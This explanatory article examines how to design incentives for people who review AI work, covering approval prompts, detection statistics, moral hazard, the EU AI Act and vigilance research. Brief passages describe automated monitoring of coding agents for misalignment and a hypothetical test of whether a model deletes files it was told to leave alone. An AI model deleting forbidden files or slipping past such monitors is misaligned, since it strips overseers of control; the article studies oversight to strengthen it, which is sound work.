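# Incentive design for people who check AI work over long periods

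## The people who check AI work and the two ways checking fails

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does or produces and stepping in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to, train them for and give them the means to carry out. These people are called reviewers, or overseers in much of the literature, and they have the power to reject, correct or report what the system does.

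Incentive design is the choice of what people gain or lose by doing a job one way rather than another. This includes pay and the chance that somebody will recheck the work. It matters for reviewers because they may read AI output for months, nearly all of it correct, and the occasional serious error can look much like the rest. Airport screeners, radiologists and auditors have worked under similar conditions for decades, so much of the relevant evidence comes from them.

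### Four checking jobs

Some reviewers approve an AI agent's actions while it works. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a set-up in which the company's coding agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and waits for the user to click "approve". Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That August 2026 post announced that several plans were switching to a mode that lets the agent run for longer without interruption. The person who approves the actions usually also wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons approval works badly.

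Other reviewers see only finished output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth expects teachers to work the same way, lightly editing grades that a model has drafted.

A third job is reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, after an automated monitor has flagged them. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs one of its models over the finished sessions of its internal coding agents and passes suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company processed tens of millions of sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 of them produced moderate alerts for human review. Many of those came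 from red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. None reached the highest severity level. People therefore read fewer than one session in ten thousand and could not catch anything the monitor missed.

Other people test models before release. A tester might spend a week trying to get an unreleased model to delete files it has been told to leave alone. This job has no queue of items and no natural end because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. A tester who reports "nothing found" may have searched thoroughly or very little.

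### Attention and honesty

When a reviewer approves an output with a serious error in it, the log doesn't show whether the failure was one of attention or honesty. A reviewer who read the output and missed the error failed in attention, which happens even to people who are trying. A reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading failed in honesty, as did one who saw the error but let it go because reporting it would have meant an hour of paperwork and a quarrel with the team that built the system.

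A similar distinction appears in the theory of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions". Self-control includes attention, and fitting intentions are close to honesty. On this account, an overseer who is unwilling to make the necessary effort is ineffective even if they meet the other three conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

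The two failures need different remedies. A reviewer whose attention has run out needs a change in the work itself, such as a break or a shorter queue. The threat of a fine doesn't help, because this reviewer already had a reason to try. It may even do damage, since reviewers who fear punishment for honest misses can protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly doubtful. A break will do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading because nobody ever finds out. That reviewer needs a real chance that skipped items will be discovered, and something to gain by objecting. Where reviewers keep quiet because they profit from approval, Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles, so that nobody oversees output from whose approval they benefit. Some arrangements cause both failures. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output, and such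 targets both reduce the time reviewers have to check the output and discourage them from checking it.

Checkers can also be dishonest by objecting too much. Hallsworth suggests that professionals who now supervise the software that took over their work may start objecting to its output from boredom or ill will, without believing it to be wrong. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of care. The two failures can also overlap. Attention takes effort, and someone who has just seen several hundred correct outputs in a row may ease off without deciding to. Automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has been reliable, is partly a lapse and partly a choice.

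### An imaginary team and the terms of detection

In a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each person checks 200 AI outputs a day, 250 days a year, and 1 output in 500 is seriously wrong. The error prevalence, meaning the share of items given to a reviewer that are wrong, is therefore 0.2%. Each reviewer checks 50,000 outputs a year and encounters about 100 serious errors, while the whole team checks a million outputs and encounters about 2,000. An eight-hour day leaves at most 2.4 minutes per output. If errors arrive at random, a reviewer will encounter none on about two days out of three.

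Now take one careful member of the team, who catches 70 of the year's 100 errors and wrongly rejects 1 correct output in 100. The year looks like this:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 70 (caught) | 30 (missed) | 100 |
| Output is correct | 499 (false alarms) | 49,401 (rightly approved) | 49,900 |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, here 70%. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer wrongly rejects or reports. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but false alarms outnumber catches by seven to one because correct items far outnumber errors.

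The careful reviewer scores lower on accuracy than a colleague who approves everything unread. The colleague is right about 49,900 outputs in 50,000, or 99.8%, while the careful reviewer is right about 49,471, or 98.9%. The approval rate is no better as a guide, since it is 100% for the colleague, 98.9% for the careful reviewer and 99.8% for a hypothetical perfect one. An idle reviewer who suspects that the manager watches approval rates can reject every hundredth output without reading it. That yields an approval rate of 99%, an accuracy of 98.8% and about one caught error a year, and the first two figures would not distinguish this reviewer from the careful one. In practice the manager would not even have the accuracy figure, because calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is what the team is there to find out.

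Two more terms come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong items from right ones, whatever their readiness to object. The response threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, is how much evidence a reviewer needs before objecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the usual formulas to the checking of AI-assisted work. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

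d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the threshold, and Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The careful reviewer has a d′ of about 2.85 and a c of about 0.9. A positive c means reluctance to object, and the more negative it is, the readier the overseer is to reject, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, spells out.

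A reviewer's detection rate can change while sensitivity stays the same, because the threshold can move. If the same reviewer starts to demand more evidence, so that false alarms fall to 1 in 1,000 correct outputs, the detection rate drops from 70% to about 41%. If the reviewer demands less and false alarms rise to 5 in 100, detection climbs to about 89%, but there are some 2,500 false alarms a year. A manager who sees detection fall has to find out whether the threshold or sensitivity has changed, which is hard to do from a small number of errors. A reviewer sees about two errors a week, so the weekly detection rate will often be 0% or 100%, and at those values the formulas for threshold and sensitivity give infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, and recommends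 estimating sensitivity across several checking items.

There is also a formula for where the threshold ought to be. A reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of a right approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)].

For the imaginary team, the first bracket is 499. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, a reviewer would be right to pass an output unless the evidence against it were overwhelming. The threshold falls to 1, where the evidence favours neither side, only if a missed error matters 499 times as much as a false alarm. The rarity of errors is therefore enough to make a sensible reviewer reluctant to flag an output. The threshold also depends heavily on whether the second bracket reflects the consequences of mistakes for the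 employer or for the reviewer. The employer may lose a fortune through a missed error that the reviewer never hears about, whereas every false alarm brings the reviewer an irritated message.

### Hidden effort

Because the employer and the reviewer bear different costs, checking is a problem of incentives as well as psychology. Psychologists can study how well people detect errors when they try, but an employer must also give reviewers a reason to try and cannot see whether they do. Hidden effort is care that the employer cannot observe directly and so cannot pay for directly. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as the problem that arises when an action is costly to the person who takes it and others observe it imperfectly. Moral hazard differs from adverse selection, which is the problem of hiring careless people,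 but a team can have both problems.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer checking the work of an AI that makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, bears a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). A wrong output therefore gets past the reviewer with probability p × (1 − q(e)). The laziest strategy is to set e to zero and submit the AI's work unchanged.

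With the imaginary team's numbers, p is 0.002. If full effort catches 70% of errors, the careful reviewer leaves 6 errors in 10,000 outputs and the idle reviewer leaves 20. An employer who samples 100 finished outputs from each has a 94% chance of finding no errors in the careful reviewer's sample and an 82% chance in the idle reviewer's. The employer can therefore barely tell them apart, even though careful checking takes the reviewer extra effort two hundred times a day.

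A bonus for the whole team does not solve this problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* restates economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 result that when individual effort is hidden and a team divides what it produces among its members, no sharing rule will in general produce the efficient amount of effort. With 20 reviewers on equal shares, someone whose extra care saves $1,000 gets $50 of it but does all of the extra work. Paying for the checking itself looks more promising. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reward that grows with the amount of verification makes workers less inclined to pass on AI output unchecked, though the effect varies with their abilities. But the employer has to be able to observe the verification, which is hard to do by watching someone look at a screen.

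These models assume that people care only about effort and reward. Many reviewers read carefully even when nobody is watching, out of professional pride or fear of what an error would do, but their employer cannot easily tell which reviewers these are.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", which means accepting a system's output over other evidence, including their own judgement. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must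 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 has no rules on overseers' pay or workload, or on testing whether they catch errors. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers (the organisations that use a system), has none either. It requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support", but leaves them free to organise their own resources. A lawyer might read a workload limit into "support", but the text does not state one. Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or for how long. The complaint is fair except on skills, which Article 26 does address.

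In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined the effects of writing a psychological concept into law. They found that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes an employer's targets and queues. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the related point that a law can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do it.

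None of these oversight duties applies yet. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in the summer of 2026 postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support its development among staff but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates come under the oversight rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030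 regardless.

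## How attention falls during a session and what rewards do about it

People who start a monitoring job carefully usually miss more after an hour, even though the work and the pay have not changed. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the Second World War, mostly by having people watch a dull display and counting the rare signals they miss. The results help employers of people who check AI work judge when in a session checking is likely to weaken, and a few of the experiments test whether money makes a difference.

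### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, he studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory. His observers spent two hours watching a clock hand move in steps against a plain white background, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump.

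Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch. Other laboratories found a similar decline at different levels of accuracy. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the subject's first 75 years, reproduces three early curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it falls from about 67% and 72% to slightly above 50%.

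These curves are group averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that individuals seldom follow them closely. A manager therefore cannot use them to predict when a particular reviewer's attention will fall.

Mackworth also tried several remedies. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Even short interruptions can help. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, people watched a similar clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked straight through detected fewer double jumps and reacted more slowly to the flashes as time went on. Both effects were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

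Urging Mackworth's observers to stay alert failed, which matters because a reminder is the easiest thing for a manager to send. The observers presumably already knew they were supposed to pay attention. A reminder gave them no rest and no new information about their performance, and it didn't change what they stood to gain.

### Sensitivity, threshold or not looking

When detection falls, the observer may have lost sensitivity, raised the response threshold, or stopped looking for stretches at a time. Psychologists have debated these explanations since 1963, and *The vigilance decrement* traces the debate from its start.

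That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the threshold rises. Their study was an odd basis for this claim because their observers' detection rate had not fallen. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported in the same year that sensitivity falls, even when observers had to choose between alternatives, so that their readiness to report could not affect the result. H. J. Jerison and R. M. Pickett proposed that observers keep deciding whether to attend to the display.

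For a while, the evidence favoured a stricter threshold as the main reason people detect less over time. John Swets reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that people consistently adopted a stricter threshold as time passed. Significant losses of sensitivity were less common, and were about 20% where they occurred. In a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, listeners who had to notice a slightly louder tone lost sensitivity if they heard 30 tones a minute, but not if they heard 15. Listeners who had to detect a tone in a burst of noise didn't lose sensitivity at either speed. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when items came quickly and the listener had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

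A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues challenged this account. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and the great majority showed some loss of sensitivity over time, with a median effect size of 0.55. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss in modern experiments could result from how sensitivity is calculated.

The imaginary team illustrates their objection. The careful reviewer checks 25 outputs an hour and wrongly rejects 1 correct output in 100, so most hours contain no false alarm. Suppose the reviewer's threshold rises during the day until detection has dropped from 70% to 41% and false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The logs for an early hour and a late one will probably both contain no false alarms. Because detection has fallen while false alarms appear unchanged, d′ calculated from these logs will fall even though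 the reviewer's sensitivity has not.

To get around the problem, Thomson and colleagues needed a task with more false alarms. They asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged creature. One group also saw occasional lures, which named creatures without four legs. When they compared responses to targets and lures, they found that the threshold for reporting a target had risen over time but sensitivity had held steady. Critics replied that the paper ignored large parts of the older literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them on that point.

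The formulas can also give misleading results when a reviewer stops looking for periods. If the careful reviewer approves every fifth output unread and checks the others as well as ever, detection falls from 70% to 56% and false alarms from 1% to 0.8%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 2.56, down from 2.85, and a threshold of about 1.13, up from 0.9. The manager would conclude that the reviewer had become less able and more reluctant to object, although the reviewer's ability and threshold had not changed for the outputs they read.

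Newer methods try to separate the three causes (lapses of attention, a stricter threshold and a loss of sensitivity) by varying signal strength. Observers miss even obvious signals when their attention lapses, whereas a stricter threshold mostly makes them miss weak ones. McCarley and Yamani used this approach in 2021 and found evidence for all three causes at once. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied it to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of attention lapses instead.

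After 75 years of research, *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation accounts for the decrement. A measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of very low false-alarm rates or of lapses, but the review considers it unjustified to claim that sensitivity never falls. It recommends reclassifying tasks by the kind of loss they produce, using measures that avoid these artefacts.

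Each cause needs a different response. Lapses need breaks or a better reason to keep looking. A real loss of sensitivity needs rest or a change that makes errors easier to see. A rising threshold may be partly sensible. A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies found that people tend to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. A new reviewer trained on examples full of errors could adjust in the same way, and paying more for catches might counteract this.

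A manager who wants to know which of these is happening has to pool data from the whole team. The outputs that one reviewer checks in the last hour of the day contain only about 12 serious errors a year. Across the team the figure is about 250, which is enough for a rough comparison with the first hour, provided somebody later finds out which outputs were wrong.

### Judging meaning instead of spotting signals

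Most of this research used clock hands, tones and flashes, but AI review seldom depends on keen sight or hearing. Reviewers more often have to judge meaning, such as whether a summary contradicts its source or what a command would delete. Psychologists call monitoring "cognitive vigilance" when its targets are defined by the meaning of symbols, such as words or numbers.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, describe the earlier results as "wildly inconsistent". In experiments that Joel Warm and colleagues published in 1984, people watched pairs of digits. When the target was any pair differing by no more than 1, detection fell with time. When the two digits also had to add up to something between 4 and 14, detection gradually improved. Others failed to reproduce the improvement with complex tasks. At the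 other extreme, Claypoole and colleagues reported in 2019 that detection dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes of a digit task and the next six.

Gyles and colleagues suspected that some of these tasks did not fit the theory well. Anyone who reads two digits correctly knows whether they differ by 1, so errors probably come from guesses and slips, which can show up as lost sensitivity in the standard formulas. Other supposedly cognitive tasks used blurred or crowded characters and may have tested eyesight instead.

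They therefore built a task in which the display was easy to read but the right answer was uncertain. Participants played cybersecurity officers and saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds. Normal network activity produced numbers averaging 490, malicious activity produced numbers averaging 510, and both varied widely. One display in five was malicious. Participants had to judge the four numbers together and press a key if they looked malicious. They received no feedback during the 12-minute session, and the analysis covered 180 people.

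Detection was about 1 percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a difference small enough to be chance. In the researchers' statistical model, two small changes partly cancelled out. The estimated share of displays that people did not attend to rose from about 5% to 7%, but people became slightly better at estimating the average on the displays they did attend to.

The threshold did not rise, which is unusual for a vigilance experiment. Gyles and colleagues think this may be because they told participants in the instructions that normal values generally lay below 500 and malicious ones above. A person can remember a number exactly, but a memory of how bright a suspicious flash looked may drift. If so, a written standard for what counts as a serious error could help keep reviewers' thresholds steady during a session.

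This experiment isn't enough to conclude that people who judge meaning don't tire, because one display in five was a target. In the study by Claypoole and colleagues, where detection fell sharply, the rate was 2% or lower. The imaginary team's rate of 0.2% is much closer to that.

The slow pace of AI review may help reviewers stay attentive. In the 1995 meta-analysis, the predicted loss of sensitivity for symbolic material was near zero at five items a minute and about 0.5 at sixty, when observers had everything they needed in front of them. When they had to compare symbols with something in memory, a slower pace did not help and may have made the loss slightly worse. The imaginary reviewers check fewer than one output every two minutes, which is well outside the range of these studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. It gives some reason to show the source document or the rule next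 to the output, so that reviewers don't have to remember it. A slow pace may not be enough to prevent a decline, since catches also fall over long coding sessions.

### Two accounts of the decline

Whether pay can prevent the decline depends on what causes it. According to the resource account, sustained attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and recovers with rest. Its supporters point out that the decline is often steeper on more demanding tasks and that lack of sleep makes it worse. On this view, a bonus may raise overall performance by making people try harder, but it cannot stop the supply from running down and could even speed up the loss, since trying harder uses more.

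The opportunity-cost account, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues set out in 2013, holds that attention falls because the task tends to lose value during a session while the alternatives become more attractive, not because a mental resource runs out. A person can attend to only a few things at once, so attending to the queue means giving up other thoughts and activities. People continually compare the two, mostly without noticing. As the alternatives gain ground, the person feels bored or strained and starts thinking about the weekend or looking at the phone. On this account, pay affects attention through what the person still has to gain or lose. Attention should drift if that amount shrinks during the session, and should decline less or not at all if it stays the same.

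Hopstaken and colleagues had participants work for two hours, and their performance declined as usual. When the researchers then offered a reward, performance recovered, and so did the pupil widening that accompanies mental engagement. This is hard for the resource account to explain, because a reward should not restore attention that has run out.

A recovery at the end of a session doesn't rule out the resource account. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes Christie and Schrater's proposal that the brain keeps a reserve of stored energy and draws on it in short bursts when the reward is worth it. The review also cites an experiment in which rewards offered during a session improved performance only briefly, as one would expect if people were using up a small reserve. A better test of the account would vary how much people still have at stake as the session goes on.

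### An $18 stake

In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tested whether expecting a monetary reward reduces the decline in attention. Participants watched photographs fade into one another, with a new one about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key when the photograph showed a city, as nine in ten did, and not press it when the photograph showed a mountain. The task is tiring enough to produce a measurable decline in attention within ten minutes.

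Every participant started with the chance to keep $18. In one version, each mistaken press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, the entire $18 depended on a single mountain with a green outline. The researchers told participants it could appear at any moment, but always showed it after ten minutes and analysed only the minutes before it. To stop people from protecting their money by never pressing, both versions also imposed the loss if they had failed to press for the city just before the mountain.

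The two versions differ in how much a participant still has to lose. With small losses, the amount still in play after t minutes of the ten is

remaining stake = $18 × (1 − t/10),

which is $9 at the halfway point and $1.80 with a minute to go. With the single large loss, it remains $18 until the green outline appears. The resource account predicts a decline in both versions, whereas the opportunity-cost account predicts little or none in the second.

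An earlier study by Esterman's group, from 2014, tested ordinary rewards. Some participants earned money for accuracy, some earned money and saw their running total, and some could shorten the task by doing well. All three groups were more accurate and steadier than an unrewarded group, but their performance declined just as much over the session.

The 2016 study found the same pattern for small losses but a different one for the large loss. The table shows the change in d′ per minute in each experiment. Each experiment had 18 participants, who each did two ten-minute tasks. One participant was later excluded from experiment 1b.

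| Experiment | First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 3 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

A decline of 0.08 a minute lowers d′ by 0.8 over ten minutes. If the careful reviewer in the imaginary team lost that much while false alarms stayed at 1%, detection would fall from 70% to about 39%. When the large loss came second, as in three of the experiments, there was no detectable decline. Average accuracy over the whole task was about the same for small losses and for the large one, so the large loss affected how performance changed over time more than its overall level.

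The results were mixed when the large loss came first. In experiment 1b performance fell as steeply as it did without any reward, while in experiment 3 it did not fall significantly. Esterman and colleagues considered whether the large loss worked in experiments 1a and 2 only because it seemed exciting after a dull task with little or nothing at stake. They think practice is the more likely explanation, because experiment 3 used the large loss in both tasks and performance still did not decline in the second. A new task may place extra demands on people that motivation cannot overcome but that ease with experience. They conclude that the resource account cannot explain the decline on its own, though it may partly explain the decline in beginners. If so, rewards may work better for reviewers who have done the job for months.

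The result could also have another explanation, because the value of attending to each picture differed too. With small losses, 25 cents was at stake on every mountain throughout. With the large loss, suppose participants expected about 12 minutes of pictures, or 90 mountains, any of which could be the crucial one. An average of 20 cents was then at stake on the first mountain ($18 ÷ 90). After ten minutes only 15 mountains were left, with an average of $1.20 at stake on each. Anyone who reasoned this way had a growing incentive to attend, which might offset a decline even if attention does run down. The experiment thus supports the idea that the timing of a reward matters, but it is less decisive about why.

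It also differs from AI review in that the crucial mountain had a green outline, whereas a serious error in an AI output has no such visible marker.

### Leaving early, and finding out how one is doing

Rewards can be time off as well as money. In *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025), students watched letters appear one at a time for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one before. They could also switch on an unrelated video at any time. The experimenters told half the students that they could leave early with full credit if they performed well enough, and that watching the video would not count against them. The promise of leaving early was false, and everyone did the full task.

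The promise slowed the fall in detection and the drift towards the video, both in the laboratory with 157 students and online with 284. In the laboratory, the median student kept the video on for about 212 of the 468 letters without the promise and for 15 with it. In the online study, motivation still fell throughout the task in both groups, but more slowly in the group that hoped to leave. Like Esterman's large loss, the promise kept the whole prize at stake until the end. The researchers see their results as support for the opportunity-cost account. Teaching people about the harm of multitasking has had limited success, and the researchers suggest this may be because it doesn't change how much people value the task itself. The same reasoning could explain why Mackworth's urging failed.

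Other experiments have found no benefit from similar rewards. *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* (Robison, 2018) used a task of about 30 minutes in which a counter on the screen started after an unpredictable wait and participants had to stop it as quickly as possible. Neither cash nor the chance to leave early improved performance. But people who could leave early said they felt more motivated and alert and that their minds wandered less, so a manager relying on a staff survey would have wrongly concluded that the reward was improving performance.

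Feedback did better. In another of Robison's experiments, it improved sustained attention and reduced mind-wandering whether or not participants had a specific target. A difficult target helped only in comparison with no specific goal. These results may not carry over in detail to judging AI outputs, because stopping a counter is much simpler and the right response is always the same. They do agree with Mackworth's finding from seventy years earlier that people maintain their performance better when they know how they are doing.

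Feedback is harder to provide when people review AI work than when they do reaction-time tasks. A computer can measure a reaction time immediately, but it may take weeks for anyone to discover that a reviewer approved a wrong output, if anyone ever does. Reviewers usually hear about their false alarms, because the team whose work they rejected complains. If that is the only feedback they get, it will teach them to object less.

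### Keeping something at stake until the end

A bonus that pays a little for every output checked resembles the small-loss version of Esterman's task. Judging by the experiments, it may make reviewers more careful overall, but their attention will probably still fall as the session goes on. To counter that decline, the employer would need to keep a meaningful amount at stake until the last output.

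Suppose a reviewer's daily bonus depends on one output, which the employer picks at random from the day's 200, and the reviewer learns which one it was right after reviewing it. The reviewer then has no bonus at stake for the rest of the day, which on average is half the day. The employer could instead give each output an independent 1 in 200 chance of counting, so that the reviewer has the same reason to read the last output as the first. An average day would still contain one output that counts, although about 37% of days would contain none.

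An all-or-nothing penalty would be a poor way to apply this to serious errors. Real errors turn up on only about one day in three, so the employer would have to plant some in the queue. The careful reviewer catches 70% of errors, so if each day's bonus depended on catching a single planted error, this reviewer would lose it on about 75 days out of 250 and have a strong incentive to reject anything doubtful. Esterman's participants could avoid the loss by responding correctly to one clearly marked picture, but an honest reviewer can read an output with full attention and still miss an error. It therefore seems safer to copy the steady timing of the large loss than its size, and to use breaks and feedback as well.

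Most of the reward experiments lasted only 10 to 30 minutes per task, while a member of the imaginary team works about 2,000 hours a year. Hopstaken and colleagues kept people working for two hours but offered the reward only at the end, and Esterman and colleagues mention a 1962 study of reward and feedback in which people stayed attentive for more than two hours. Some psychologists doubt that laboratory results extend to ordinary work at all. Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in attention is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watch over something they don't care about. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* responds with evidence of similar declines among drivers of automated cars and in military surveillance. Airport studies of session length are closer still to a reviewer's working day.

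Over several months, reviewers' performance could improve or decline. At a conference on vigilance in 1961, one researcher reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, which Broadbent explained as a gain in sensitivity through practice. Reviewers might therefore improve over the weeks even though their attention still falls during each session. But a threat of loss that holds people's attention for ten minutes may become routine after a month. None of the reward experiments described here followed people beyond a single session, so they offer no evidence on how quickly that happens.

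## Why people miss the rare errors of a reliable AI

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested and have just started work. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs in addition to the decline in attention during a session. It matters more as AI improves, because the remaining errors become rarer.

### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that roughly resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer.

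| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

When tools were rare, the volunteers found a smaller share of them but also missed fewer, because there were fewer to miss. For every 10,000 pictures, they found 4,650 of 5,000 tools when half the pictures contained one, and 70 of 100 when one in a hundred did. Similarly, a more reliable AI can let fewer errors through even if it makes its reviewers less effective, but the reviewers contribute less.

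Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about missing a hammer. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues therefore tested 125 newly trained airport screeners. The test was part of the evaluation that ended their training, so most presumably wanted to do well. They still detected threats less often when at most 5% of the simulated bags contained one than when half did.

Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment at a Boston hospital, where researchers slipped 100 breast-screening cases into the normal workflow over nine months. Half were cancers, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When a group of radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. Wolfe suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening. But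 some of the gap could have other causes, since a special reading session differs from a working day in more than how often cancers appear.

The imaginary team's error rate of 0.2% is lower than the rates in nearly all these experiments. The closest evidence comes from a luggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Those frequencies are for each kind of item, and the game had 78 kinds. An AI's serious errors also come in many kinds. If the team's errors were split evenly among ten kinds, each reviewer would encounter a given kind about ten times a year.

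Some of this missing is sensible. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.85, like the careful member of the team, who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. In the standard model, the best threshold is

c = ln β* ÷ d′,

where β* is the strength of evidence that justifies an objection. With errors in half the outputs, this reviewer should catch about 92% of them. At 1% prevalence the figure is 43%, and at the team's 0.2% it is 23%. Catching 70%, as the careful reviewer does, is the best policy only if a missed error matters about 38 times as much as a false alarm. An employer who thinks the true ratio is at least that high has to give reviewers a reason to act on it.

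### Stopping early, wanting more evidence, or pressing the wrong key

Psychologists have proposed three causes of the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and his colleagues first suggested that people stop searching too soon. Each time they correctly report that nothing is there, they get a little quicker, until they give up before they would have found the target. People may also see the target but have come to want more evidence before they report it. Or they may press the "nothing there" key out of habit just as they notice the target.

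The three causes of missed errors should have different effects. Stopping early should mainly reduce sensitivity, because the person has examined less of the material. A stricter threshold for reporting errors should reduce false alarms as well as catches. If the cause is a habitual key press, people know they have made a mistake and can correct it if allowed to.

Fleck and Mitroff tested the last of these predictions in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

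| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Almost all the corrections (94%) repaired misses. People who had no correction key also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the miss, which suggests that they sometimes realised their mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect disappears when people can correct themselves. That is a strong conclusion from ten people per group. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, and a study that small could easily fail to detect a real difference.

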